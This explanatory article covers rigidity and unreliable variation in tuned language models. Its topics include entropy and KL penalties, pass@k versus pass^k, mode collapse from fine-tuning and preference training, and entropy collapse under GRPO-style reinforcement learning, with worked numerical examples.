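# Stability and exploration in trained models: rigid behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and unreliable variation

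## What do stability and exploration mean in a trained model?

A trained model is stable when it responds in much the same way each time it gets the same kind of input. It explores when it tries an output or action other than the one it currently favours. Language models need some of both, and so do agents, which developers build by giving a language model tools and a task. Training generally makes behaviour more stable. This helps on familiar work, but the model may then keep to a learned response when the input calls for a different one, a failure known as rigidity. For example, a support agent might go on applying the usual refund rule after the shop has put a new one in its instructions. The opposite failure is excess variability, where results differ for no useful reason between runs or between two wordings of the same request, as when the agent grants a refund on Monday and refuses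 an identical request on Tuesday.

### A model as a policy

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs or actions, given an input. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. In a simplified case, suppose a customer writes that a parcel is late and the model has only two possible replies. Its policy for that input could be to apologise with probability 0.9 and ask about the order number with probability 0.1.

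Sampling temperature changes how outputs are drawn without changing the model. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 the odds in favour of the apology fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the question comes up a quarter of the time. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 81:1. A temperature of zero means always choosing the most likely option.

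Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible outputs, and its unit is the nat. The parcel policy has an entropy of about 0.33 nats. An even split between the two replies would have 0.69 nats, and a policy with only one possible output has zero. Low entropy doesn't show that a model is right, since a model can put all its probability on a mistake.

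Developers shape a policy in stages. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and so picks up many ways a person might answer a complaint. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to imitate example outputs, such as a thousand replies by experienced support staff. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If asking for the order number settles more complaints than apologising does, the model becomes more likely to ask for it. These replies are on-policy data, meaning examples that come from the model being trained, whereas SFT examples usually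 come from another source.

To measure how far a stage of training has moved a model, researchers compare it with a reference model, which is the model as it was before that stage. The usual measure is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same output. If the reference model splits its replies evenly between two options and the tuned model splits them 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence of the tuned policy from the reference is 0.37 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. The direction matters most when tuning removes one of the replies altogether. The divergence of the tuned policy from the reference is then only 0.69 nats, while the divergence of the reference from the tuned policy is infinite. Some training methods limit this divergence or some other measure of departure from a reference.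 Papers call these limits KL budgets, trust regions or cost limits, and the term "deviation budget" covers them all.

Entropy and KL divergence both describe a policy on particular inputs, so a small change on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee a small change on unfamiliar ones. An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the inputs in a model's training or tuning data. For a support model tuned on English messages about kitchenware, a Portuguese message about a prescription medicine would be out of distribution. But the label depends on which data the input is compared with. The pretraining text probably included plenty of Portuguese, so the message is unlike the tuning data but similar to text the model saw earlier.

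### What can vary, and when a model explores

"Variation" can refer to three separate things, and research on reliability goes wrong when it runs them together.

One kind of variation is giving different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the absence of this variation consistency, and measure it by running each task five times. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

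A model can also give different outputs for equivalent inputs. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" make the same request, but a model might handle each wording identically on every run and still treat the two differently, which would make it consistent but not robust. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because this ratio compares averages, gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out. A model that solved half the tasks only in the original wording and the other half only in the paraphrase would get a perfect score.

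Models trained with the same method also vary. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of one recipe produce somewhat different policies. A customer who uses one deployed model never notices this variation, but it matters to a researcher comparing two training methods. If the researcher trains one model with each method and finds the second more rigid, the methods may not be the reason, because two runs of the same method might have differed by as much.

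Exploration also happens both during RL and in use. During RL, a reply that the model rarely gives can score well, and training then permanently raises its probability. A reply that the model never gives cannot receive a score, so what RL can discover depends on how widely the policy spreads probability across replies. In use, an agent may try a second route after a first one fails, or a system may draw many outputs and keep the best. The weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) normally stay fixed during use, so this exploration doesn't change the policy.

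Drawing many outputs can help a lot if there is a way to recognise a good one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 short problems with automatic tests. A version with extra tuning on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from exploring depended on having a checker.

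### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can each score 80% on a benchmark in different ways. Model A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every task with probability 0.8, independently on each attempt. We can't distinguish them from one attempt per task, but we can from repeated attempts, using two measures that Chen and colleagues and later researchers used for opposite purposes.

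Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, a metric Chen and colleagues credit to Kulal and others (2019). Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, where a company cares more about whether every customer gets a solution than about whether the agent can find one. If a task succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks.

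| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.328 |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Majority of five attempts correct | 0.80 | 0.94 |

A fails rigidly, making the same mistake on every attempt, so neither retrying nor taking a vote among five attempts helps. B fails unreliably, so a vote helps a good deal and a checker helps even more. But if a company used B for the same five-part routine every day, with no checker and no retries, all five parts would go right on about one day in three. Researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts, which is zero for A and high for B.

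A's failure on every attempt shows only that another attempt would not help. The cause may be rigidity in the strict sense, where the model applies a learned response in the wrong place, or the tasks may be too hard for the model. Distinguishing between these requires a different kind of test, such as changing a familiar problem so that its usual solution no longer works.

Researchers have to estimate both measures from a finite number of attempts. From n attempts with c successes, the unbiased estimates are 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If eight of ten attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Plugging the observed rate of 0.8 into p^5 gives 0.33, and this method overestimates pass^5 on average. The consistency score has a similar bias. With only five runs per task, Model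 B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by luck.

The estimates also assume that attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels the wrong order, for example, its next attempt starts with that order already cancelled. Attempts may also share a hidden condition, such as a fault in a tool they all use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is then at least as high as the independent formula predicts from the average success rate, and proposes treating a large gap as a warning that the attempts are not independent. Model A has the same kind of gap for a different reason, which is that its success depends entirely on which task it gets. Its average of 0.8 would predict a pass^5 of 0.328,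 but the true value is 0.80.

Most real models are mixtures of A and B. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solves in a single sample with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex is close to reliable on the first. In a hundred attempts, it would almost certainly solve the second at least once, and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. Their simulated customer also words its messages differently on each run, so the 25% reflects variation across wordings as well as across repeats.

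Newer results are similarly mixed. On 48 tasks of one type in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts at 31.2% of tasks and on at least one attempt at 54.2%. It therefore solved 15 tasks every time, 11 only some of the time and 22 never. On 18 tasks of another type, it never succeeded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also separates the tasks that an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some. It treats the average success rate as capability and the share of tasks solved every time as reliability. The number of tasks in each group is more useful for deciding what to fix than either measure alone.

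### Two older ideas

Exploitation is using the option with the best record so far, and exploration is trying another to learn more about it. The tension between them goes back to a problem in statistics. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described a player who has two coins of unknown bias and receives $1 for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average, compared with someone who knows which coin is better. Keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss approaches zero. The player schedules some tosses of each coin in advance, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise uses whichever coin has the better record. The scheduled tosses let the player recover if early results favoured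 the worse coin by chance, and they add less and less to the average loss because they make up an ever smaller share of play. Later writers named such problems multi-armed bandits, after slot machines.

The stability-plasticity dilemma comes from work on brains and neural networks. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name to his own 1980 paper. The dilemma is how a system can learn quickly without forgetting just as quickly, as people do when they learn a new friend's face and still remember their family's faces. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe two ways a system can fail. Too much plasticity causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old learning, while too much stability causes entrenchment, in which early learning blocks later learning. They attribute entrenchment in older networks to the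 way the size of each correction depends on the slope of a unit's output curve. The slope is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, so a unit with a wrong output at either extreme barely changes. Adding 0.1 to the slope removed the advantage of early-learned items in their simulations, although an earlier study had still found the advantage after a similar adjustment.

Researchers have since begun to study plasticity in language models. Han and colleagues measure it by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a task and testing how well it then performs. They varied weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step, and found that models pretrained with values above the usual default performed better after fine-tuning. Some of these models had looked worse at the end of pretraining. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current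 standards.

The bandit problem and the stability-plasticity dilemma are easy to confuse because both involve a tradeoff between the familiar and the new. The bandit problem is about choosing actions when the only way to get information is to act. The player keeps a full record of every result, so forgetting plays no part. The stability-plasticity dilemma is about changing a network without ruining what it already does. It arises even when the learner chooses nothing, as in SFT, where someone else supplies all the examples. A deployed model with fixed weights can explore but cannot forget. RL involves both problems because the outputs a model tries become the data used to change its weights.

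## Why does fine-tuning narrow what a model produces?

A pretrained model gives some probability to many ways of answering a complaint or starting a poem, and fine-tuning shifts that probability onto a smaller set of outputs. Some of this narrowing is intended, because wrong and harmful outputs should become rarer. But tuned models also lose variety among equally good outputs. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most likely value in a distribution.

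### Imitating a set of examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to an example output. Suppose a shop collects 1,000 replies to complaints about late parcels, and 900 begin with an apology while 100 begin with a question. The average of −ln p is lowest when the model apologises with probability 0.9. If the model began with an even split, the entropy of its choice between the two openings would fall from 0.69 nats to 0.33. SFT therefore copies the spread of its examples as well as their content, and it narrows the model's outputs whenever the examples vary less than those outputs did before.

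Fine-tuning can also make a model's output less varied than the training examples. Most training sets contain one reply to each prompt, and repeated passes over the same pairs can push the probability of that reply towards 1. Features the examples share, such as a polite tone or a standard length, carry over to prompts the examples never covered.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows the effect of the examples. The study traced 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its stages of training. It drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the vectors. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million examples by only two teacher models, and SFT reduced its diversity by 62% compared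 with the base model, which had only been pretrained. The reduction was 38% for the "Instruct" version, which learned from more varied sources.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, so this second round of imitation restored some of the lost variety. We would expect this if SFT moves a model towards the spread of its data. But the comparison doesn't prove that the number of teachers was the cause, because the Instruct examples also differed in format and left out the written reasoning.

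### What RL with a KL penalty aims for

RL without any restraint would favour putting all the probability on the top-scoring output, however odd that output was. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability for an output y, p(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

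Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out which policy would maximise this objective if training succeeded perfectly. The derivation is short:

1. Give each output a weight w(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of all the weights.
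2. Dividing each weight by Z gives a set of probabilities, p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
3. Since r(y) = β ln(w(y)/q(y)), the reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes −β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/w(y)).
4. This equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. The best policy is therefore p*.

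The ideal tuned model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the reference model answers a maths problem with a correct algebraic solution with probability 0.6, a correct geometric solution with probability 0.3, and a wrong solution with probability 0.1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1, the probability of each correct solution is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000, before rescaling.

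| | Reference | Equal rewards for correct solutions | Algebra earns 0.2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solution | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.937 |
| Geometric solution | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.063 |
| Wrong solution | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

If the correct solutions earn equal rewards, the wrong solution almost vanishes and the correct ones stay at 2 to 1, so all of the lost entropy comes from removing the mistake. A bonus of 0.2 for algebra raises its odds over the other correct solution from 2 to 1 to about 15 to 1, a factor of exp(2). If the scores come from a model of human preferences, a 0.2 difference might reflect only a slight preference for one method's layout.

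A stronger penalty preserves more of the geometric solution's probability, but also more of the wrong solution's, because it penalizes departures from the reference whether or not they are improvements. At β = 1, the bonus would shift the ratio between the correct solutions only to about 2.4 to 1, but the wrong solution would keep more than 3% of the probability.

### Is the narrowing built in?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, with common settings, the optimal policy for the RL objective is narrow. More computing power or a better training algorithm would then only bring the model closer to that policy. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability, and they describe two ways the usual objective fails to produce such a policy.

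When correct outputs earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities never change. If the geometric solution had started at 0.003 and the algebraic one at 0.6, algebra would stay 200 times as likely whatever the penalty's weight, β. When rewards differ, relative probabilities change exponentially with the gap. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, if two outputs start equally likely, the one with a reward 0.1 higher ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

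Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the amount of narrowing but doesn't prevent it. Many researchers had blamed the direction, arguing that penalising the reference's divergence from the tuned policy would preserve variety because the penalty becomes infinite if the tuned policy drops any output that the reference allows. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum in this case is βq(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Correct outputs with equal rewards still keep their original ratio. In the maths example, the bonus of 0.2 would make algebra about 8 times as likely as geometry, instead of 15 times.

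*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every output with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability after tuning. This is true, but the wrong solution in the table keeps a probability of five in a million, and a good output with that probability would be just as hard to find. The two papers differ mainly in how much probability an output needs to count as covered.

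*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to narrow comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The formula supports this, because any output with less than the top reward loses all its probability as β approaches zero. The paper's remedy divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

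GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which raises the rewards of good but unlikely outputs. In the maths example, it would add 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to the geometric solution's reward, making the correct solutions equally likely after training. They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Under ordinary RL, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number. With adjusted rewards, many runs chose 1 and 2 almost equally often.

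Under the theory, equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s in this experiment. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but the formula does not explain why any settled on 2. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the training process, which reinforces outputs that happen to appear early and so makes them more frequent.

Training can also stop far short of the optimum. The RL stage for Olmo's Think model used no KL penalty, yet semantic diversity rose by 4% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT had already left this model so narrow that RL could only widen it. RL did narrow the Instruct model, which had more variety left. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its diversity fell by 37% of the base model's level. So the formula shows which way training pushes a model, but not how much a particular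 run will narrow it.

The adjusted rewards had mixed results in a more realistic test. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests, the better version of their method produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.96 for a standard RL algorithm. Its answers also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But semantic diversity was 0.193 with either method, below the base model's 0.220.

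### Raters who prefer familiar text

Part of the narrowing may come from human raters. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), they rate or compare outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that seems familiar, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings such as people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure.

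They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, and write the reward as r = r_true + α ln q(y), leaving aside a noise term. Here r_true is the real quality of the output and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Typicality bias creates a small, systematic difference in reward, which the formula magnifies. Among outputs of equal quality, the bias has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent 1 + α/β is 2, so the algebraic solution goes from twice as likely as the geometric one to four times as likely, even though neither is better.

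Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical reply more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. The association is clear, but typicality itself may not be the cause. Typical text may also be easier to read or better organised, and raters could be rewarding those qualities, since matching the pairs on correctness doesn't control for them. We also can't put 0.57 directly into the formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

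Typicality bias also cannot explain narrowing that occurs before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. About 70% of the loss occurred during SFT. The bias may well explain some of the later drop, but the paper goes further than this evidence supports when it calls the bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

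### How much variety do models lose?

West and Potts reported in 2025 that base models beat aligned ones (those tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences) at tasks that call for unpredictable output. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites this result for creative writing in particular. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with each model answering every question ten times at a temperature of 1. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned model. All ten fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model. The grouping relied on shared pairs of neighbouring words, so two phrasings of the same claim could count as different answers. This probably overstates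 how many separate ideas the base model produced.

Fine-tuning can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that in stories by Olmo's Think model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during tuning, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that diversity had improved.

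The Think and Instruct models kept similar shares of the base model's semantic diversity, 38% and 34%. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had already lost most of its diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL kept 93%, but they had also improved much less. On GSM8K they answered between 49% and 61% of problems correctly on one attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have kept their diversity largely because training had changed them so little, so they are weak evidence that RL is harmless and that SFT and DPO cause the loss.

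Similar answers are common across models from different companies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, and chose 100 for detailed tests on 25 leading models. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and used a sampling method that screens out unlikely tokens, 61.2% of pairs of answers still exceeded 0.8.

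Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", with a smaller cluster about weaving. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. A user who asks several chatbots for fresh ideas may therefore get much the same idea from each.

These figures describe finished models, so they don't separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining. Answers to the same request also resemble each other more than unrelated texts do because they share a subject. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on one another's outputs. Typicality bias would produce the same pattern if base models trained on similar text give the highest probability to similar answers. The study also found that reward models and automated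 judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. If a reward model misses real disagreement, training on its scores does little to preserve it.

Tuning also makes models worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models fitted human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen. This matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents, because a simulation needs to reproduce the differences between people.

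Comparing a model's answers with one another can miss variety within each answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of what researchers mean by diversity, cites a 2025 study by Lake and others in which aligned models gave more similar responses, but each response covered more perspectives, so a reader who sees only one may be better informed.

### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that a tuned model gives a typical answer to any request, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied set when the user asks for a distribution of jokes.

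In creative writing tests, the method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. On Tulu 3, it kept the diversity of poems at around 30% through the later stages of training, while diversity with ordinary requests fell to 10.8%. Diversity increased more in larger models. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

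The extra variety was also useful for making training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions each, then fine-tuned smaller models on the questions with worked solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions written one at a time, but rose to 37.5% with questions from the best version of verbalized sampling.

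The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities (verbalized sampling), so the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. Probabilities helped more with stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit on simple questions with many valid answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request and 87.2% with a request that included probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

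Karouzos and colleagues more pessimistically conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fully repair the loss. When they prevented Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering, diversity stayed almost the same, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. This shows that the written reasoning did not cause the narrowing, but the experiment didn't test requests for a list. Together, the results suggest that tuned models keep much of their range but rarely show it when asked for a single answer.

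### When narrowing is the benefit

When a customer asks for a delivery date, only one answer is correct, so varied answers would include mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that all their Olmo models, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. On this test, then, tuning mainly made the model answer correctly more often and added little to the range of problems it could solve.

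To separate this benefit from a real loss, they compared the drop in diversity among all outputs with the drop among correct outputs only. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained after they excluded wrong answers, so most of the lost variety was in mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, 83.4% remained, so tuning had mostly narrowed the range of acceptable answers.

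Removing mistakes can increase useful variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites a 2025 study of programming by Shypula and others, in which preference-tuned models used less varied wording and syntax than base models but produced more programs that were both valid and different in meaning. Ten samples with eight working programs may offer more choice than ten very different samples with only two that work. Creative writing is harder to judge this way. An automated judge preferred the tuned Olmo model's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the tuned stories were 63% less semantically diverse. This helps someone who wants one good story but may not help an editor who needs a hundred different ones.

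The case for narrowing is strongest for harmful outputs. Suppose a base model would give dangerous instructions in response to 1% of a certain kind of request. If safe replies get a reward of 1, dangerous ones get 0, and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned policy would give dangerous instructions less than once in a million such requests. But this depends on scoring harm correctly. If an unpopular but reasonable opinion also gets a reward of 0, it becomes just as rare.

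Narrowing also makes a model's uncertainty harder to detect. One way to check a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree. *The Alignment Tax* points out that this check stops working when a tuned model's answers converge. On the 28.5% of questions where all ten of Qwen's answers fell into one group, the check could not distinguish a correct answer from a repeated mistake.

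## What happens when a model explores too little or too much during reinforcement learning?

RL can reward only the answers a model produces, so if a model always gives the same answer, training cannot reinforce a better one. A model that answers almost at random rarely produces an answer worth reinforcing. Most research on these two failures concerns RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code.

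### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm in these studies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
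4. Training makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly. But if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

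Rare solutions often don't appear in a group. By the pass@k formula, a solution of probability 0.01 appears in 7.7% of groups of eight, and one of probability 0.001 in 0.8%. Groups of 32 would raise these to 27.5% and 3.2%, but the model would have to write four times as many answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs a new way of reasoning on the problems with no correct sample.

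Rare solutions also become less likely when training rewards common ones. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the score of one token takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they already had. If training rewards a model's usual algebraic method where geometry would also have worked, the model becomes less likely to use geometry as well as less likely to make mistakes.

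Training would favour common solutions even if the model could try every solution at once. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that, under the basic form of policy-gradient training, the score that determines an output's probability rises by the product of that probability, the output's advantage and the learning rate. The score of a correct solution with probability 0.3 therefore rises thirty times as much as that of an equally good one with probability 0.01. This helps explain why the models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to pick 1 or 2 mostly settled on one number, although both numbers earned the same reward.

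### Why entropy collapses

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming without a KL penalty or any other control on entropy. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. Over 2,400 training steps, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training produced only 7% of the gain in accuracy.

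The paper explains the fall with a formula. For a method called natural policy gradient, which is slightly simpler to analyse, a small training step changes entropy by about

−η Cov(ln p, A),

where η is the learning rate, p is an output's probability and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the outputs that the model already favours also tend to have higher advantages, and entropy then falls. With ordinary policy gradient, pA takes the place of A.

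In the maths problem from the previous section, a model gives a correct algebraic solution with probability 0.6, a correct geometric one with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is 0.14 and entropy falls. If only the answer with probability 0.1 were correct, the advantages would be −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the covariance would be −0.14 and entropy would rise.

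A competent model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones, so most training reinforces the likely answers and lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and measured the covariance between how likely an output was and how well it scored relative to the average. The covariance stayed positive throughout, rose and fell with how fast entropy was dropping, and was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. Much of the entropy collapse therefore comes from practice on problems that the model can already solve.

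Wang and colleagues' rule for single tokens is that raising a token's score increases entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H) and reduces entropy if it is above, where H is the entropy at that point in the text. In the parcel policy from the first section, H is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.72. Rewarding the question, which has probability 0.1, would therefore increase entropy, and rewarding the apology, which has probability 0.9, would reduce it. A full GRPO step moves the threshold somewhat, but the pattern is the same.

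They also prove that, when the answers come from the current model, these upward and downward effects average out to zero before advantages enter the calculation, so to a first approximation repeated updating does not by itself reduce entropy. Entropy collapses because the rewards go mainly to tokens that were already likely.

### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on test problems followed entropy closely during training, according to the equation

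R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.6. Accuracy is then 43.5% when entropy is 0.5 nats, 49.5% when it is 0.05 and 50% when it is zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling. A run that has got down to 0.05 nats has only half a percentage point left to gain, however long it continues.

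A curve with only two constants fit more than 200 measurements from a run. For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy 200 steps later. Their predictions of final accuracy were typically off by 0.5 percentage points for maths and 1.9 for programming. The curve stayed the same when they replaced GRPO with two other RL algorithms, which suggests that the ceiling on accuracy depends on the model and its data.

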